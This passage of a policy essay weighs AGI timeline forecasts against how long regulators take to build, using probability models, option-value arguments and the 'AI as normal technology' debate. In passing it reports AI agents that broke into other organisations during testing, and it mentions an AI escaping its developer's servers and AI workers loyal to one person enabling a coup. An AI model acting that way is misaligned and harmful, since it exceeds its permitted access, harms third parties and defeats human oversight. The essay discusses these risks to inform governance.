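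### The case for longer or broader timelines

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in July 2026 that the best short answer to when AGI will arrive is "We don't know". His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% confidence interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress.

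One of his reasons is that nobody knows how much further models have to go to reach AGI. Models keep mastering one benchmark and then struggling with the next, and there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten. Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling on schedule, nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. Kokotajlo's April forecast, for example, cut the length of the tasks an automated coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

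Ord spoke before METR's assessment, so his median might be earlier now. But he was arguing against overconfidence in either direction. He couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he thought governments were paying too little attention to that possibility.

Other researchers have expected a longer wait. In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued for timelines of several decades and predicted that remote work would be fully automated around 2045. In a survey that spring by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Both the forecast and the survey are old for this field. Developers have also changed their methods since, so someone could have agreed with the 76% and still expect AGI soon.

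The table gives the dates by which each forecaster saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. The August forecasts come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Ord's dates assume that he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before his interval as after it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What arrives | 10% | 50% | 90% |
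|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI able to do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | – |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | After 2126 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
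| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Even in a group famous for short timelines, one member said in August that there was a 10% chance AI would not fully take over programming until after 2070.

### How wording changed the answers

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to one of two questions about almost the same event. The forecast was 2047 when the question was when AI could do every task, and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

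An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions also told people to consider what was feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it. The date forecast for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Researchers had considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before forecasting the date for every occupation, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they didn't think of when asked about "every task".

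A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Some researchers named the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, while others gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. The second group tended to give later forecasts. The 2047 date combines both kinds of answer, so even that date depends partly on how the questions were worded. Many researchers evidently had no settled view of when AGI would arrive and worked one out on the spot.

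### Will AI speed up its own development?

The biggest substantive disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate implies for Anthropic's researchers. A model's ability depends on its training compute and the quality of the methods. If each contributed half of past progress, and total progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, the methods must be improving three times faster than before.

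Finding better methods takes labour from researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. On this reasoning, AI already helps as much as making each researcher think, read and type ten times faster would. The calculation fails if Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from more experiments.

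What happens next depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings of AI efficiency away and that the first doubling takes six months. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general:

- If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, all ten take about 19 months.
- If every doubling takes six months, they take five years.
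- If each takes 30% more time than the one before, they take about 21 years.

Nobody can yet measure that percentage well enough to know which case is closest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ord thinks runaway improvement is credible but unlikely, because writing code may not be the hard part of AI research. Someone also has to choose worthwhile experiments and come up with new approaches. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

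How much AI already speeds up programmers is hard to measure, and disagreement about it moves one forecast by two and a half years. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which the benefit programmers get from AI doubles every five months. The benefit is 1 when AI makes programmers twice as fast, and an automated coder arrives when it reaches 19, which means they are 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting instead from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in April gives autumn 2027. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, and starting from 4% gives spring 2030, though METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

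### Limits of computing power and data

Ord expects growth in computing power to slow. Part of the past growth came from companies spending more and moving existing chip production over to AI, and neither can continue forever. New factories take years to build. Models have also learned from much of what people have written, and each year's new books and papers add little.

Kaplan's account makes these limits look less serious. If better methods have contributed most of the recent progress, models can keep improving even as the growth of training compute slows. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find those methods. A chip shortage could therefore slow the discovery of better methods too.

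### Benchmarks and real work

The fastest progress has been on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well there because a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and be scored immediately on each attempt. By contrast, Ord argues that an AI learning to run a café profitably in this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

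METR's November update, which included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models, found the same weakness. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is some evidence that AI research won't be fully automated in the next few months.

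Ordinary office work is also difficult for AI models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An earlier critique, Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, pointed out that no model at the time had succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of METR's tasks.

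These results show that benchmark scores exaggerate how close AI is to replacing people, but they don't show by how much. A model that falls slightly short of an employee's standard in November might meet it by spring. A sceptic would need to show that AI's judgement is improving slowly, and there is less evidence about how fast it is improving than about how good it is now.

Tadepalli makes a stronger objection to the shortest forecasts. METR's assessment was about AI research, and an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to become superhuman at medicine or management. Anyone who already thought before November that progress would stall between AI research and other fields has no reason to change their mind because of METR's assessment. AI 2027 predicts that this step will be fairly quick, which is a large part of why its forecasts are so short.

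### Is "five to a hundred years" still a fair range?

As of December 2026, a fairer range is one year to a hundred, because five years is now too late for the lower end. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of AI that surpasses top experts by the end of 2027. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the chance is still about 5% in the next 13 months. Ord, whose main point is that forecasters are overconfident, gave about a 10% chance of something at least as dramatic as AGI within three years.

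AGI could still be a hundred years away, but the 2116 forecast is weak evidence for this because it is three years old and depends heavily on how one question was worded. Ord's interval is better evidence, because he gave it in 2026 and explained why progress might stall. However, a hundred years is the far end of his range, and his median is only 12 years away. People who publish detailed forecasts also tend to think AGI might be close, so their median dates may be too early.

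## How likely is AGI to arrive before the checks are ready?

If a government started building a regulator today, the chance that AGI would arrive before the regulator was ready could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how likely AGI is in the next ten years, and much less comes from disagreement about whether it might take 80 years or 150.

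Suppose again that a government waits *s* years to start, building takes *b* years, and AGI arrives in *a* years. The check is late if *a* < *s* + *b*. Cryptographers make nearly the same comparison for quantum computers, which could break many of the codes that protect the internet. *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) gives the example of an organisation that needs 11 years to replace its codes when such computers are ten years away. The organisation is already too late, although nothing has gone wrong yet. With AGI, nobody knows *a*, so we can only estimate the probability that the check will be late.

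### An illustration with invented odds

Suppose AGI will certainly arrive between 5 and 100 years from now, and each doubling of the time is equally likely to contain its arrival. There is then a 23% chance that it comes in 5 to 10 years, another 23% for 10 to 20 years, and the same again for 20 to 40 and 40 to 80. The remaining 7% falls between 80 and 100. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is

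*P*(*t*) = ln(*t*/5) / ln(20)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 20 is 100 divided by 5. The median is about 22 years. This is an illustration and not a forecast, but it makes the effect of a delay easy to calculate.

If a check takes ten years to build and work starts now, AGI has a 23% chance (ln(2)/ln(20)) of arriving before the check is ready. If the government waits five years to start, the check is ready in year 15 and the chance rises to 37%. A three-year check started now would be ready in time, because under these odds AGI has no chance of arriving in the first five years. If the government waits five years to start that check, it would be ready in year 8, and AGI would have a 16% chance of arriving first.

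Forecasts from late 2026 suggest that one year is a fairer lower end than five, so the second row of the table uses one year. The third row uses the original range of 5 to 100 years but with a uniform distribution, so every year is equally likely.

| Odds of AGI's arrival | 10-year build, start now | 10-year build, start in 5 years | 3-year build, start now | 3-year build, start in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
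| Log-uniform, 5 to 100 years | 23% | 37% | 0% | 16% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 years | 50% | 59% | 24% | 45% |
| Uniform, 5 to 100 years | 5% | 11% | 0% | 3% |

Two people can both say "somewhere between 5 and 100 years" and disagree about the risk by a factor of four. With uniform odds, each year has about a 1% chance, while with log-uniform odds the chance falls from 6% in the first possible year to 0.3% in the last.

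The lower end of the range also matters much more than the upper end. Take the ten-year build with log-uniform odds from 5 to 100 years. Doubling the upper end to 200 years cuts the risk only from 23% to 19%, while halving the lower end to two and a half years raises it to 38%. An argument about whether AGI could take two centuries is therefore not very useful to someone planning a regulator. (With uniform odds, neither end matters much. Moving the lower end from five years to one takes the risk from 5% to 9%.)

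Delay can add the most risk for checks that are quick to build. If AGI's arrival is log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 100 years from now, waiting five years to start raises the risk that AGI arrives first by 21 percentage points for a check that takes three years to build, but only 9 points for one that takes ten. The increase depends on the ratio between the two finishing dates, which is larger for a move from year 3 to year 8 than from year 10 to year 15. The quick check is still less likely to be late than the slow one if both start together. If the range begins at five years instead of one, the difference in added risk nearly disappears, because the quick check can then wait two years at no risk.

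### Which odds look most like real forecasts?

Published forecasts look more log-uniform than uniform. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, Ord compares several forecasters with very different median dates and finds that their curves have nearly the same shape, an early peak followed by a long tail. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. If a check takes ten years to build and work starts now, those odds imply about a three in four chance that such AI arrives first.

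Log-uniform odds don't perfectly match most forecasts, since they are highest at the start, whereas most forecasters expect the chance to rise for a few years before it falls. But a lower end of five years is clearly too late for Ord, who gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have some influence, so he reckons that a new book of his has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late. Under the invented odds in the table's first row, he would have had no reason to worry about this.

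A larger group of experts expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which works out to roughly 20% and 40% overall. These figures fall between those from log-uniform odds over 5 to 100 years (32% and 52%) and uniform odds over the same range (8% and 20%). On the experts' numbers, a check that takes ten years to build has a bit under a 20% chance of being late if work starts now, and about a 25% chance if work starts in five years.

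Those figures may be too low for two reasons. The survey counted AGI only once it was on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and a company might have AGI internally well before then. The experts also may not have known how capable models already were. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours.

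### Relaxing the assumptions

So far *b* has been a fixed number, but nobody knows how long a check will take to build. This uncertainty alone doesn't increase the risk. If the ten-year build is equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, the chance that it is late falls slightly, from 50% to 47%, under the odds that run from 1 to 100 years, because finishing five years early reduces the risk more than finishing five years late increases it. Political failure could easily matter more than any error in estimating the build time. If there is a one in three chance that the bill fails and nobody tries again, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

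Sarma and colleagues warn that danger could also come before AGI does. Mosca dealt with a similar complication. An organisation that must keep its data secret for five years has to change its codes at least five years before quantum computers arrive, because a thief can copy the data now and decode it later. If dangerous abilities appear *g* years before AGI, the check is late when *a* < *s* + *b* + *g*. If *g* is three years and the odds run from 5 to 100 years, the chance of being late rises from 23% to 32% for a ten-year build started now, and from 0% to 6% for a three-year build. With odds from 1 to 100 years, the three-year build's chance of being late rises from 24% to 39%.

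An AI that could replace a leading company's programmers could be one such early danger, because it might greatly speed up AI research. The latest median date for such an AI in the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues was January 2030. If work on a check started in December 2026 and took three years, the check would be ready in December 2029, so even on that forecast there is close to a 50% chance that the AI would arrive first.

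Rapid progress might frighten governments into working faster, which would lower the risk. For example, an unmistakable warning might come three years before AGI and lead officials to work twice as fast. If they start the ten-year check now, they finish in time as long as AGI is at least seven years away. With odds from 5 to 100 years, the risk falls from 23% to 11%. But if they don't start until the warning, the work takes five years even at double speed, so they finish two years too late, whatever the odds. The three-year check would take a year and a half at that speed, so they could wait for the warning and still finish in time.

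Society may not be able to count on such a warning. AI models have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers had expected to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues note that no single one of these milestones changed policy dramatically. The break-ins of 2026 did get a faster response, but it was voluntary. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of experts on European AI policy thought AI was likely to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and only 28% thought robust global governance was likely by the end of the decade. Alarm can also speed up AGI development as well as work on checks. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent as well as regulators.

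The last assumption, that a check does nothing until it is finished, is too pessimistic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar inequality to compare the time between important changes to an AI system with the time people need to assess them and respond. It cautions that a slow response doesn't prove that safeguards will fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may hold back deployment until a response is ready. A half-built regulator can help in the same way. Suppose the ten-year check provides half its protection after three years. With odds from 1 to 100 years, AGI has a 24% chance of arriving before there is any protection and a 26% chance of arriving when there is half. The average loss is then 37% of the full protection, compared with 50% if the check were useless until complete.

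However, a check can be ready in time and still be the wrong one, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act would have been. A regulator that opened two years before AGI but had powers over the wrong models would still count as a success in all of these calculations.

### A regulator that can block a model

A national regulator with the power to block a model would probably take three to eight years to build, judging by how long laws, rules and hiring have taken elsewhere. The table gives the chance that AGI would arrive before the regulator is ready, first for a three-year build and then for an eight-year build. One failed bill in Congress could easily cause a two-year wait.

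| Odds of arrival | Start now | Start in 2 years | Start in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 5 to 100 years | 0–16% | 0–23% | 16–32% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 years | 24–45% | 35–50% | 45–56% |
| Ord's forecast | 10–36% | 20–44% | 36–52% |

The last row uses the four points in Ord's essay for Forethought: roughly 10% within 3 years, 20% within 5, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. It assumes log-uniform odds between consecutive points. This row is probably the most realistic, though still a little low because Ord wrote before METR's November assessment.

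By Ord's estimates, a determined government that started now and built the regulator in three years would have a 90% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. One that took eight years would have a 64% chance. Starting five years later would lower that chance as much as taking five years longer, since both delay the finish by five years. A government that did both would be late about half the time.

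A mature regulator would take about 7 to 15 years to build, partly because its technical standards take years to develop. One international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years, which the head of an industry safety group called far too long, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If AGI's arrival time is log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 100 years from now, AGI has a 42% to 59% chance of arriving before a mature regulator is ready, even if work on the regulator begins today.

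All these figures would be too low if AI 2027 is right to give a 35–65% chance of AI that surpasses top experts before 2028. A regulator started now could not be ready before the end of 2029, so its chance of being late would be at least that high. A new testing body without legal power takes one to two years to set up, so it might just be ready in time.

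## Does such wide uncertainty favour acting now or waiting?

Not knowing when AGI will arrive is a good reason to start building regulators and collecting information now. It is a weaker reason to restrict AI development now, because society would lose far more from a restriction if AGI turned out to be decades off. People who argue for acting now or for waiting often don't specify which they mean.

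### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a government gains by delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more. As an invented example, suppose a new kind of AI has a one in three chance of being dangerous. Restricting it would benefit society by 60 if it is dangerous and harm society by 20 if it is safe. Restricting it now is worth about 7 on average (60 × 1/3 − 20 × 2/3). If the government can learn the truth within a year, it can wait and restrict the AI only if it is dangerous. That is worth 20 on average (60 × 1/3), about 13 more than restricting it now.

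Waiting becomes less attractive if the disaster might come first. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous AI does its damage during that year. Waiting is then worth 20(1 − *q*), which is still better than restricting now if *q* is below two-thirds. But this assumes the restriction is permanent. If the government could repeal it after a year, the loss from restricting a safe technology might be 2 instead of 20. Restricting now would then be worth almost 19, and waiting would be better only if *q* were below about 7%.

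Irreversibility therefore supports both sides, since an AI disaster or a bad law may be permanent. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The short history of AI law offers little support for this, as governments seem able to loosen AI rules quickly, at least when companies want them to. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office, and the EU needed only eight months to postpone part of its AI Act.

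### When early work is most useful

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considered when people should work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters. He compared people to the nearsighted, because distant threats are hard to make out. Someone who spends a decade on one AI danger may find that a different danger mattered more, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. He thought research on a specific problem, if done too early, could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

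Other work is more useful when people do it early. Ord's examples include correcting a wrong course, gaining lasting skills or influence, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also requires many successive stages, though he was less sure how early that work needs to start. By this reasoning, a government should train AI testers long before it writes detailed rules for models that don't exist yet.

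When Ord wrote, surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His own median estimate for transformative AI is now about 12 years away, with roughly a 10% chance within three. Nearsightedness about distant risks is a much weaker reason to wait when AI may arrive that soon.

In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, argued that people should give extra weight to dangers that might come early, because fewer people will have had time to work on them. Suppose people will have done 1,000 years of work on AGI safety if AGI comes early, and 10,000 if it comes late. If each doubling of the total is equally useful, one more year of work is worth ten times as much in the early case. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of coming early should then put slightly more weight on that case than on the late one.

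Cotton-Barratt's argument fails if AGI comes too early for the extra work to be finished. A regulator that takes ten years to build does little good if AGI arrives in three. The argument is therefore stronger for quick projects, such as a testing body, than for slow ones.

### What early rules can get wrong

AI rules that use training-compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today (California's threshold) would take fewer than 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) in a little over two years.

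Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete, because developers can also make models more capable in other ways. California counts the computing power used in later rounds of training towards its total, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions.

Legislators partly anticipated that thresholds would go out of date. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can apply the strictest rules to a model below it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An outdated threshold is a much more serious problem when replacing it takes another bill than when officials can do it in a month.

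Some laws are obsolete almost from the start. In 1992 Congress tried to control digital home taping by regulating recording machines. Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer soon made most of that law irrelevant. They also blame overregulation of nuclear power for probably hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because cheap nuclear energy could have replaced fuels that pollute the air. If AGI would speed up medical research, delaying it would also lead to early deaths.

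Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after suppliers seemed likely to become legally liable for more injuries.

Strict rules can also give the state too much power, and they can protect the companies that are already ahead, because new competitors find it harder to pay for lawyers and licences. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that a hasty government takeover of AI on security grounds could entrench concentrated power. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers could build AI workers loyal to one person, which might make a coup possible even in an established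 democracy. Waiting doesn't remove this danger, since a few companies would hold the power instead.

Leicht thinks most rules for superintelligence written today will address the wrong problems, and that governments should first make sure they can still make good decisions once AGI begins to disrupt jobs and politics. He expects years to pass between AGI and superintelligence, and says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid jump. If the jump took months, governments would have almost no time to make the decisions he wants to postpone.

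### A model of learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when a society should adopt a powerful technology slowly. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but nobody knows whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

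In a simple version, where the two technologies are equally productive at equal quality, an industry should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

*O* and *N* are what the industry can produce today with the old and new technology, so the left side is its immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss, where *μ* is the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is how often such disasters strike per year, and *η* is the chance of being unable to switch back. The expression in brackets is what the industry would then lose, where *δ* is the damage as a multiple of output, *gₒ* and *gₙ* are the two growth rates, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

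Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using it would then be unable to stop, and would suffer damage worth one to five times their output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. The best time for the last industries to adopt it is after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

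In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the future will be much richer anyway. The size of the effect depends heavily on the rates assumed. The discount rate in the example is 4%, so *ρ* − *gₙ* is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and 0.2 in the faster one. The formula divides by that difference, so future damage counts seven times as much in the faster case. Nobody knows these rates precisely enough to take the 60 years literally.

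Some of the results change with the assumptions. If the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. If rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best even when misuse would be very harmful. The model also has no rival country. It deals with how industries use a technology already developed, so it leaves out the harm an AI could do before any industry adopted it, for example by escaping from its developer's servers.

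Gans challenges the assumption that people learn just by waiting. Suppose an AI product brings a benefit of 1 a year, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 4 a year. A year's use is worth −0.2 on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would ban it. But if a year of use would reveal any harm, and the government could then withdraw the product, the second year would be worth 0.7 on average, which makes trying it worthwhile. If nobody could withdraw it, the second year would also be worth −0.2, and trying it would be a mistake.

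Gans was mostly concerned with familiar harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. Laboratory tests are poor at predicting how millions of people will respond to a chatbot, so there is a good case for releasing it and watching closely. Loss of control is different, because learning about it through use could mean suffering the disaster. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were somewhere in between. The developers learned a lot from models they were still testing, but the harm fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part.

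### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI could matter as much as electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the production line.

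AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could move to harder roads only after the cars had performed well on easier ones. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now old, but it shows that many people can try a technology without relying on it much.

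If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have decades to adapt. Organisations will also test an AI system on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so they should catch a badly flawed system early.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters can still catch the theft. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. That fails once somebody leaks or copies a model. It could also leave everyone relying on the same few models with the same flaws, like the shared flaws in Microsoft Windows that once let computer worms spread.

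They list "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI, including more research on risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. They would also encourage competition and open models. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policy based on probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has good data for calculating them. A similar objection applies to estimates of how likely a regulator is to be late. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is a sensible rule for choosing policies, but it doesn't avoid forecasting, because the claim that institutions have decades is also a forecast.

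### Their case in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They agreed that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can use AI to attack companies without the reorganisation that companies need to adopt it. Safety from such attacks depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. For years, people have been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than humans can, and these became mainly a tool for defence.

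They accepted that limiting access to a dangerous model might help for a while. But they estimated that openly published models were only months behind the best private ones, and thought that keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require ever wider controls on what companies and researchers may publish. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later eased the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

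The argument about open models is strong against trying to keep an ability scarce after it exists, but weaker against slowing the most advanced developers, because the open models that follow theirs would probably arrive later too. Amodei hoped that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, and a lag of a few months between private and open models doesn't refute that. A rival country that didn't slow down would be a bigger problem for his plan.

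In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. His talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), gives reasons to doubt that such a breakthrough would quickly change everything. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. His team also found that AI agents' reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, even though the agents became much more accurate. In August, the pair published early evidence, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

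*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind AI 2027, predicts that AI will begin a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and end up able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. It also says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway.

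Events since then have supported the critics more. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic falls well short of the discontinuity Narayanan described, but it makes such a discontinuity easier to imagine. The break-ins challenge the framework more directly, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, and these agents attacked other organisations while still in testing. Slow adoption may well give workers and schools years to adapt but give regulators no extra time to stop the next escape.

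### Capacity, disclosure and restriction

Much of this disagreement disappears when building capacity, requiring disclosure and restricting development are considered separately. Building capacity means hiring experts, setting up secure places to test models and giving officials legal powers they may never need. Requiring disclosure means making developers report what they are building and what goes wrong. Restricting development means stopping them from training or using certain models. The table lists the main drawbacks of each if AGI is near and if it is far away.

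| Step | Cost if AGI is 3 years away | Cost if AGI is 30 years away | Worth starting now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | Public money, and experts who are hard to hire | Perhaps $3 billion for testing, some of it wasted | Yes |
| Requiring disclosure | Staff time and some risk of leaking secrets | Decades of reports, many of little use | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Restricting development | Delayed benefits and perhaps a lead for rivals abroad | Decades of lost benefits, outdated rules and protected incumbents | Only if narrow, or if AGI is probably near |

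Capacity is cheap compared with what it might protect. The $3 billion figure is based on America spending $100 million a year on its federal testing centre, the sum Representative Obernolte suggested. That is about 30 cents per American per year. Winter and Bullock would go much further, avoiding strict rules for now but spending almost unlimited money preparing to regulate, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it. They also think a government that starts preparing only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

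A regulator needs legal powers to do more than make requests, but officials may abuse a power that Congress created for emergencies. Requiring a published standard, a quick appeal to a court and regular renewal by Congress would reduce that risk. These safeguards would also make a mistaken restriction easier to undo, which greatly strengthened the case for acting in the earlier example.

Disclosure has unusually broad support. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency among their no-regret policies, and Winter and Bullock also want governments to have better information, although the two pairs disagree about how likely a sudden transformation is. But reports can reveal secrets to rivals, and a small company might struggle to write them. California largely avoids the second problem by exempting smaller developers from its strictest requirements.

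Whether to restrict AI development now depends heavily on which forecast one believes. Someone who believes the AI 2027 group's latest forecast has good reason to accept large sacrifices to slow AI down, while someone who expects AGI around 2050 has good reason to wait. Competition complicates both positions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected a new class of technology within two years. In *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that slowing down would likely be good, but he saw no coordinated global effort to do it.

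A restriction can also be conditional. Xavier proposes rules that take effect automatically when a model shows a particular ability or a certain kind of incident occurs. For example, a law could forbid developers from letting an AI system train its successor without human supervision. The law would already be in place if AI could do that next year, and would have almost no effect on developers until then if it took another 30 years. The trigger would have to depend on tests of what a model can do, which are still fairly poor, because computing power has already proved an unreliable guide.

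## What could narrow the gap?

A check is late if AGI arrives before the check is ready, so governments can narrow the gap by building checks faster or by slowing AI down. On Ord's forecast, a regulator that takes eight years to build has a 36% chance of being late. Building it in four years would cut that to about 16%, and so would halving the speed of AI progress. Building checks faster has fewer opponents, but if the shortest forecasts are right, only a slowdown would leave enough time.

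### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can pass a rule now that has no effect until a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, a law could require a person to approve every training run once an AI system can do a month of AI research by itself. The drafting and voting, which could take 18 months to four years, would be finished before anyone needed the rule. The regulator would then need only the weeks it takes to run the test, provided it already had testers.

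American banking law has worked roughly this way since 1991. In the 1980s, officials had let insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress then set capital thresholds that force regulators to act. Once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to close it within 90 days. The rule left officials less room to delay, but in the 2008 crisis it still took effect late. Congress's auditors concluded in 2011 that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in serious trouble.

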